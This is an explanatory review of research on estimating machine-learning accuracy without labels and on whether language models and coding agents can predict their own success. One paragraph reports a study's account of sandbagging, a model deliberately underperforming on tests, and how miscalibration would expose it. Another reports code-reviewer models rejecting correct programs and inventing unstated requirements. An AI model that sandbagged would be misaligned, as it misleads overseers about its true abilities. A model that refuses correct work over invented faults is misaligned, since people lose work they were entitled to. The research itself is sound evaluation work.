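ATC did poorly on subtypes that were missing from the training data (last row), such as a breed of dog absent from training photographs that included other dogs. In a similar test with 26 classes of objects, ATC was off by 18 points. The other methods did worse, but an error of that size could still make a poor classifier look usable.

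ATC is only partly self-prediction, because it combines the classifier's own confidence scores with a threshold that the developer sets using labelled data.

### Newer methods and harder tests

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC's estimate depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Taking the square root of every score, for example, would move the threshold but leave the estimate unchanged. Nearly all common ways of scoring confidence produce the same order, and therefore the same estimate, when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three or more. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the first set is less spread out and gets a higher score from measures that use all three numbers. Garg and colleagues usually got the best results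 with one such measure, negative entropy. Maaz and colleagues preferred the maximum after testing on three sets of texts, though the differences were small.

A single threshold can misestimate accuracy if a classifier is more overconfident about some classes than others and the new data contain more of those classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore fits a separate threshold for each predicted class, using the validation accuracy within that class.

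Other methods estimate accuracy from how often a classifier predicts each class. Suppose 30% of the original X-rays showed pneumonia, and the classifier gives that label to 50% of the new ones. If the true share is still 30%, at least 20% of the new X-rays must be mislabeled. Confidence Optimal Transport applies this reasoning to the full set of predicted probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that this method relies on the classes being about as common in the new data as in the old. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used a transport-based method for radar detectors and found that most of its error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. The estimates were also less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted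 classes.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures and found that the best ones combine confidence with the spread of predictions over classes. The most reliable was the nuclear norm, which is high when a classifier is confident about individual images and its predictions cover many classes. This approach works less well when one class dominates the new data.

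Yu and colleagues ran a broader test, with 10 methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, they measured how closely a method's ranking of the networks matched the order of their true accuracy. They counted a method as effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. ATC passed on 19 of the 29 datasets and the nuclear norm on only 7, so the success Deng and colleagues reported may depend on their choice of datasets and networks. Because the test measures only order, a method can get a perfect score while overestimating every network's accuracy by 20 points.

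Nine of the ten methods passed on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur, but none passed on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On chest X-rays of ill women, a group on which the networks did especially badly, ATC's correlation was 0.05 and six methods had negative correlations. Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks were wrong about such groups with high confidence, a kind of mistake that no confidence threshold can reveal. Their example is a network that has mostly seen blond women and dark-haired men, and so confidently labels blond men "not blond".

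### Why no method works for every shift

Better methods cannot solve this problem in general, because the new inputs do not determine the labels. For example, a classifier might call a patient ill whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. At the original hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. The shadow appears in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so the classifier is right about 450 ill patients and 350 healthy ones, or 80% of all patients.

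At a new hospital, 840 of 1,000 X-rays show the shadow. One explanation is that more patients are ill but the illness looks the same as before. If 900 are ill, 810 of them have the shadow, as do 30 of the 100 healthy patients, which makes 840. The classifier is then right about the 810 ill patients with the shadow and the 70 healthy patients without it, or 88% of all patients.

Another explanation is that shadows are more common for some other reason, such as the patients' age, but indicate illness as reliably as before. At the original hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of patients without one were healthy. If those rates still hold, the classifier is right about 630 patients with a shadow and 140 without one, or 77% of all patients.

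The X-rays could be identical in both cases. The classifier would then give the same answers with the same confidence, and any method that uses only the images and the old labels would produce the same estimate for both. That estimate must be off by at least 5.5 points in one of the two cases. More extreme changes, such as a new scanner that produces shadows in healthy patients, would make the possible error larger.

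Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift, the old labelled data and the new inputs are together enough to work out how likely each label is for each new input. Someone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as solving the original task.

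Every method without labels therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this works only if the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Importance weighting would give the correct 77% in the second case but miss the 88% in the first. Confidence Optimal Transport would have the wrong class proportions in both. ATC works only if the share of scores above its threshold still matches the accuracy, which a developer can't check without labels.

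A few labels from the new hospital can correct these estimates. Suppose a method estimates 80% accuracy for all the new images. On 100 of them that a radiologist has labelled, it estimates 81% but the true accuracy is 74%. Subtracting the 7-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 73%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends to other measures, including AUROC. If the labelled images are a random sample of the new ones, the corrected estimate no longer depends on the method's assumption about the shift, though it still has sampling error.

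### A few labelled questions

Another way to estimate a language model's accuracy on a new task is to ask it a few questions and check the answers. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested this on seven multiple-choice tasks. They calculated a model's accuracy on a random sample of labelled questions and compared it with the model's accuracy on the remaining questions, repeating this 100 times for each sample size. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points, and the last column shows how far the model's average confidence was from its accuracy.

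| Model | 1 question | 4 questions | 16 questions | 64 questions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

For the two older models, four labelled questions were more useful for estimating accuracy than the model's confidence. For Qwen3.5-4B, average confidence was about as useful as 25 labelled questions. Only the confidence column shows the model's own prediction of its performance, which comes from the probabilities it gives to the answer options rather than from a number it states.

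A tester can learn more from the same number of questions by using other models' results. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The tester estimates the difficulties from the answers of many earlier models. The new model then answers a small selection of questions, which is enough to estimate its ability and predict its score on the others. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates ability from 50 of 37,682 questions, choosing each one based on the model's previous answers.

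Describing a model by a single ability is a strong simplification, and it fails when some "hard" questions are easy for that model. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), this approach did well on tests of law, medicine and mathematics but much worse than the alternatives on a translation test. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses several abilities instead, with data from 65 models on 109,564 questions. By also considering the price of each question, it cut the number of tokens needed for testing by more than 80% without making the predictions worse. In all these methods, the model only answers questions and doesn't predict its own score.

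### Scores on other benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and companies often publish a new model's scores on dozens of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked how many of these scores one could predict from the rest. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a program, BenchPress, to predict scores for the 77% of model-benchmark pairs that had none.

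BenchPress converts percentage scores to log-odds and rescales each benchmark. It then predicts a score by adding the overall average, the model's general strength and the benchmark's general easiness. Without the rescaling, a model one unit of log-odds stronger than average would have a predicted score of 80% on a benchmark where the average score is 60%. Where the average is 90%, the same advantage would raise the prediction to only 96%. BenchPress then corrects each prediction with two more numbers per model and two per benchmark, which capture patterns such as a model doing better at coding than expected from its general strength.

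Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's scores and predicting them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points, which is fairly good, since a change of test software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart. A second program, which judged how reliable each prediction was, could pick out a fifth of the predictions with a median error of 1.8 points.

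Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest, and got a median error of 3.9 points. This error is too low, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, which is selection bias again. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error.

A more realistic test used 27 newer models, and for each one BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. Known scores counted as zero error here too. Some models had little more than 20 scores, so ten known scores could make almost half of the errors zero and lower the median considerably.

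BenchPress is a formula that predicts other systems' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had a language model, GPT-5.5, predict each missing score from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. When given the names, GPT-5.5 may have recalled some published scores instead of predicting them. Its forecasts are also weak evidence about self-prediction, because GPT-5.5 is only one of the 84 models in the table.

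### A written description

Before a benchmark exists, there are no questions to sample or scores to compare. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict results from a description of the test alone. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A language model then described each test, including its task, data source and scoring method, but not the benchmark's name or any results. Other language models used these descriptions to predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

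GPT-5 did best, with a mean error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. These errors are about a third lower than the 21.4 and 23.0 points from always guessing the average score. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average, and GPT-5 had a lower error than they did on these cases.

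GPT-5 might have seen some of the published results in training. To minimize this risk, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from newly released papers and obtained predictions before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 with web search had a mean error of 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. Its error was 9.3 points on the 23 predictions where it stated confidence above 50%.

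Predictions with an error of 14 points are too inaccurate to replace a test, but they may be accurate enough for choosing which benchmark to build. When two parts of the same benchmark differed only in content, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher score much more often than chance, and it was more reliable when the true gap was large. Many of its worst errors came on tasks with several dependent steps, where it underestimated how quickly small mistakes add up. In other cases, its predictions were too close to the score expected from random guessing.

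Nearly all of these forecasts are about GPT-4 and GPT-4o rather than the model making them. In one exception, Park and colleagues asked GPT-5 with web search to predict the mean error in their own forecasting experiment before the paper was searchable. It predicted 16.0 points, and the main result was 14.7.

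## Can language models say in advance which tasks they will get right?

A developer can also ask a language model to forecast its own success before it starts work. In an early attempt, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they could answer it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* calls this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know".

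### Training a model to predict its own success

To create the training data, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which makes two thirds the best forecast for that question. They also gave the model an extra output that turns its internal activity at the last token of the question into a probability, and trained this output together with the rest of the model.

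P(IK) measures a model's chance of answering correctly, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can be right about three times in four by picking at random, even with no knowledge of composite numbers.

The table shows results for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (learnable numbers). For AUROC, a question counts as a success if the model answered it correctly more than half the time.

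| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

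The forecasts were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to get them right (AUROC 0.928). But its probabilities were too high or too low overall, so its Brier score was much worse than after training that included arithmetic. For stories, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

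Most of these errors on unfamiliar tasks were underconfident. Word problems were not among the four training tasks, and there the broader training improved the ranking but replaced underconfidence with overconfidence. (The Brier scores for word problems look better than they should, because the model failed most of them and a low forecast was nearly always right.)

P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues added a helpful document to a trivia question or a correct hint to a maths problem, even though they had trained the model only on questions without such additions.

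Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it, and this can distort its probabilities. Anthropic's largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. These versions appeared very poorly calibrated, because such training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. A temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 95% into 76% when there are two options, largely corrected this on three different tests. The training had apparently inflated the probabilities without destroying much of the information in them. The experiment tested probabilities only for answers the model could see, so it doesn't show how the same training affects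 P(IK).

### Asking for a percentage

In most later experiments, researchers skip the special training and ask the model for a number. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. They told the model not to solve the problem yet, warned that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for its likelihood of success as a percentage. The model then attempted each task separately. They turned off hidden reasoning for both the estimates and the attempts.

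Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information about which tasks they would solve. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and AUROC appeared to rise. The GPT and Llama families showed neither trend, but several of their models had a higher AUROC than most Claude models.

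A model can get an AUROC above 0.5 without any information specific to its own abilities. The models other than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, all solved the same 271 tasks and all failed the same 193. On those 464 tasks, a model could predict its own results from a good estimate of how hard each task is for language models in general.

Barkan and colleagues also point out that overconfidence would interfere with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model aims to score exactly 50 out of 100, so it attempts 50 tasks it expects to solve and deliberately fails the rest. If it can solve only 35 of those 50, it scores 35. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice, though this protection would disappear if calibration improved.

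People no longer use these models mostly for short tasks with reasoning switched off. Suvarna and colleagues used longer terminal tasks, and each model gave its chance of success after seeing only the task description. The table compares the average forecast with the actual success rate, in per cent, on two benchmarks. Each forecast shown is the model's success rate plus its measured overconfidence.

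| Model | Easier benchmark: forecast | Easier benchmark: actual | Harder benchmark: forecast | Harder benchmark: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 62 |
| Tmax-9B | 77 | 55 | 56 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 42 | 63 | 22 |

All three models were overconfident, and the two small ones (Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B) were much more so than GLM-5.2. On the easier benchmark, the small models' forecasts were only 6 to 9 points below GLM-5.2's, although their success rates were 18 and 31 points lower. On the harder benchmark, each model's forecast was lower by at least four fifths of the drop in its success rate. The forecasts seem to have reflected the difficulty of the tasks fairly well, but the models' own ability poorly.

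Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. On the easier benchmark, its success rate is 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, and its average forecast is about 3 points lower. It is therefore less overconfident, mostly because it succeeds more often.

Some individual forecasts were also better than the averages suggest. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 gave itself a 96% chance and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues used overconfidence and Brier scores rather than AUROC, so their results don't show how well each model ranked the tasks by its chance of success.

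Larger models can also make large errors. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex was almost as overconfident before its repairs as Qwen3.5-9B was here.

### Comparing models with people

Overconfidence might be less of a concern if people were just as bad at predicting their own results. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tests. In one, participants guessed what each of 20 quick sketches of everyday words depicted. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by choosing whether the true number was higher or lower than a given one. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, many based on private records, so no one could look up the answers.

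Each test began with a few practice questions, after which participants learned the correct answers. They then predicted how many of the remaining questions they would get right, answered them without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. Between 110 and 164 people took each test. Each chatbot took the drawing test 30 times and the other tests 100 times.

| Test | Participant | Predicted before | Actually right | Estimated after |
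|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
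| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini's result on the drawings is the most striking. Even after practice with feedback, it predicted about 10 correct answers but recognised fewer than one drawing on average. Doing the task made its estimate worse, raising it to more than 14.

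Only the drawing test fits the claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's news release about the study, that people alone appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. On trivia, both Claude models gave more accurate estimates afterwards, while people became so pessimistic that they thought they had done worse than they would have by guessing.

Averages also make people look more accurate than they are, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Before the trivia test, people's average prediction was almost exactly right, but individual predictions were off by 3.5 questions on average. ChatGPT-4o's average prediction was clearly too high, yet its individual predictions were off by a similar 3.4 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's by only 2.2. All 100 runs of each chatbot used the same 22 questions, so Sonnet's good result may partly reflect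 the choice of questions.

These predictions are totals for a whole test, so they can't show whether anyone knew in advance which questions they would get right. Cash and colleagues measured discrimination from the confidence participants stated with each answer. For the drawings, AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for people and both chatbots. Even Gemini, which guessed correctly in only about 28 of 600 attempts, was usually more confident when it was right. With so few correct guesses, its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.85. On trivia, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 0.65. On the university questions, neither people nor any model scored above 0.58.

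### Difficulty and underconfidence

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident on trivia both before and after the test. It was also the most accurate participant, which suggests that whether a system is overconfident or underconfident may depend on how hard the questions are for it.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On the easier science and reading questions, every model except the smallest was underconfident. The models stated their confidence along with their answers, so this is indirect evidence about how well they predict their performance in advance.

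Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test that varies difficulty directly. Each question states a person's sex and that they lived to at least a certain age. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables show how likely each guess is to be right, as well as the best score any guess could achieve. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on the easiest versions.

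Reasoning models' confidence matched their scores much more closely on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models. For every 10-point drop in the best possible score, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in reasoning models and 7.3 in chat models. It rose by the full 10 points in Claude Haiku 3, so that model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Barkan and colleagues may therefore have made some models look worse by switching reasoning off, although reasoning models had no such advantage in their tests of longer tasks.

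People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This pattern can occur without a general tendency toward overconfidence. Suppose a model's confidence is always 35% plus half its true chance of success. On tasks it solves 30% of the time, it will be 50% confident, or 20 points overconfident. At a success rate of 70% it will be calibrated, and at 90% it will be 80% confident, or 10 points underconfident. If a model's confidence varies less than its success rate, it will eventually shift from overconfidence to underconfidence as tasks get easier, unless its confidence is too high at every level of difficulty.

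This makes it hard to compare models on a fixed benchmark. A stronger model finds the same tasks easier, so its overconfidence can fall even if it is no better at judging itself. This may explain GLM-5.2's lead over the two small models and part of the improvement across the Claude family. It can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT and Llama models in the same experiment became more capable without becoming less overconfident.

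Forecasts of outside events also show that language models are not always overconfident. Cash and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 predict American football results for nine weeks. It predicted that it would get 67.1% right and got 66.4%. Gemini predicted the winners in nine Oscar categories, and over 15 runs its average score and average predicted score were both 6.13. But all 15 runs covered the same ceremony, and the same forecasts would have looked overconfident if two favourites had lost, so the match is weak evidence of how Gemini would do on other events.

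### Changing the question

The format of a question affects calibration even when the subject stays the same. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their models became less accurate and much worse calibrated. The models were biased against choosing that option, and examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know ...?*, a preliminary study on the website LessWrong, tested models on decisions that depend on how sure they are of what they know. Their performance also differed between multiple-choice and short-answer questions, partly because each model had its own threshold for acting on its confidence.

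Developers can also ask a model to rate things other than its confidence. In a study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models finished each task and then rated the effort it took and their ability to do it, among other things, from 1 to 10, with confidence last. The researchers treated low effort as a prediction of success. On hard tasks, the AUROC of each model's most predictive rating was 6.7 points higher than that of confidence for proprietary models and 8.9 points higher for open-source ones (on a scale of 0 to 100).

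These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the best of seven noisy ratings will usually beat any particular one of them on the tasks used to choose it. But which rating did best was seldom random. Effort was most often the best, especially on tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. Effort and ability were competitive with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence, such as having the model reason first or list four possible answers.

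The ratings complement each other, but a developer needs labelled results to combine them well. Averaging them lowered AUROC by roughly 0.1 compared with confidence alone. A program trained on past successes and failures to combine all seven raised it by 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open-source ones on hard tasks.

In a separate test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the model for ratings before it attempted each task. They found that ratings of effort and ability were also more reliable signals for choosing which tasks to answer. This is promising for an agent that has to accept or decline work, but an effort rating of 7 can't be read as a probability until someone has compared such ratings with results.

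### One estimate for a whole kind of task

A company may want to know whether a model suits a kind of work before looking at individual cases. It could ask the model about the work in general, or run the model on some cases and combine the results. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches using four models and 31 tables of data. A typical task was to read a diabetes patient's record and give the probability that the patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The models received no labelled examples.

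Ren and colleagues measured success by how well a model's probabilities ranked the patients. The calculation is the same as AUROC, but it compares patients who returned with patients who did not, rather than the model's successes with its failures.

Each model first received a description of each task and was asked to predict how well it would do, as a ranking score, a rating from 1 to 5 or a number between 0 and 1. The three weaker models' replies were almost useless for predicting their actual performance, but those from GPT-4o, the strongest model, were somewhat informative.

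Ren and colleagues then ran each model on up to 1,000 rows of every table, without looking at the correct answers. GPT-4o's average stated confidence predicted its performance well, but the other models' averages did not. The spread of the predicted probabilities was the most useful measure for all four models. It explained 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores across the tables and 27% for a small Llama model. The spread is probably useful because a model that gives nearly every patient a risk of about 30% has found little in the records that distinguishes them.

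To check this on more tasks, Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns in the same tables, for a total of 316 tasks. GPT-4o mini's ranking score averaged 0.72 overall and 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of its probabilities was at least 0.4. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, so on these tasks the model gave most cases a probability close to 0 or 1.

A developer can calculate the spread of a model's probabilities only after the model has worked through the cases. However, this requires no labels, and running a few hundred cases may cost very little compared with a full deployment. A large spread does not guarantee good results, because a model's probabilities can vary widely without being related to the outcome. Some tasks in the experiment had both a large spread and poor results.

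Testing the model on a related task was a worse guide to its performance on a new one than one might expect. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in ranking scores was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. So a model that predicts one fact about hospital patients well may be close to guessing on another.

Within a task, predictions near 0 or 1 were usually more accurate than those near the middle, even when all the probabilities were too high or too low. This pattern was strongest on the tasks that a model did well. On tasks it did badly, its probabilities were less useful for finding its mistakes. This is a problem for a company that plans to have people check only the uncertain cases, because those tasks need the most checking.

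## Do AI agents predict better as they work?

An agent that has read the code, attempted a repair and run some tests has more evidence about its chances than it had at the start, so its predictions should improve. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks and gives each one a 50% chance at the start. Partway through, half of the tasks are going well and half badly. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second eventually succeed, an agent that updates its estimates to 80% and 20% improves its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16 and its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.8. Its average estimate stays at 50%, because calibrated estimates average to the success rate at every stage. An average that rises or falls steadily as the agent works therefore suggests miscalibration.

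### Before and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs and extensions. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Before the work began, a second agent using the same model saw the task and the existing code. After the work was finished, a fresh agent saw the task and the patch (the set of edits), and could read the altered code but not run it. The table shows average estimates and AUROC, with 95% intervals for two of the models.

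| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |

Seeing the patch made Gemini's estimates less extreme, though they were still 55 points too high on average. The other two models' averages hardly moved. AUROC was lower afterwards for all three models, but no single difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find the consistent direction suggestive, but three models would all move in the same direction one time in four by chance, and these three worked on the same tasks. Seeing the patch brought no clear improvement in the ranking, but the data do not show that it made the ranking worse. Every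 Brier score, before and after, was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then focuses more on how sensible the edits look and less on how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, getting the exact name of a setting wrong in Chromium, the browser's underlying software. The reviewer that saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The example fits the explanation, but the overall drop in AUROC is too uncertain to confirm it.

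### Falling confidence midway

In a third condition, the second agent read a record of the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

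Kaddour and colleagues call this loss of confidence "cold feet". It occurred on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. GPT's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12, and Claude went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. But confidence fell on both successful and failing tasks, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points. Claude's estimates fell more on the tasks it completed (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A developer who stopped every run in which the agent lost confidence would therefore stop good and bad runs almost indiscriminately.

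Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it had only 22 successes, so that figure is about as uncertain as those in the first table.

Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% when the agent saw three quarters of the work and 61% when a new agent saw the finished patch. The actual success rate was 27% in both cases. The estimates seem to depend heavily on whether the work looks finished.

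### Asking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to search for bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success. One patch that failed was meant to add a missing identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance. The reviewer told to search for bugs found that a later step would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%.

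The new instruction improved calibration for all three models. The last two columns show how many percentage points the average estimate fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

| Model | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bugs first | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bugs first | Fall on passing patches | Fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
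| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

GPT's estimates fell by the same amount whether or not the patch worked, so the bug search didn't help it distinguish working patches from failing ones. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, though a constant estimate of 35% would have an ECE of zero. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches than for working ones, which suggests that the search found real information, but neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

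Unlike Platt scaling, the bug search needs no labelled results, but it costs 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

Any instruction that lowers estimates will improve calibration when most patches fail, as they did here, but it could do harm when most patches are correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each one met its requirements. In one condition, a model that answered no also had to explain the fault and fix it. On one set of 164 tasks, this reduced the number of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted from 4 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, accepting 1 faulty program instead of 4 and rejecting 59 correct ones instead of 43. In their explanations, the models often reported logic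 errors that did not exist or added requirements that nobody had stated.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that models' judgments of the same code were also highly sensitive to less obvious cues in the prompt, such as the order of the options or a claim about who wrote the code.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work to predict its own success. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, which was rarely too few. After each call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding with the calls it had left. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the model that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

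Researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, expecting their predictions to improve as the models became familiar with each task. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

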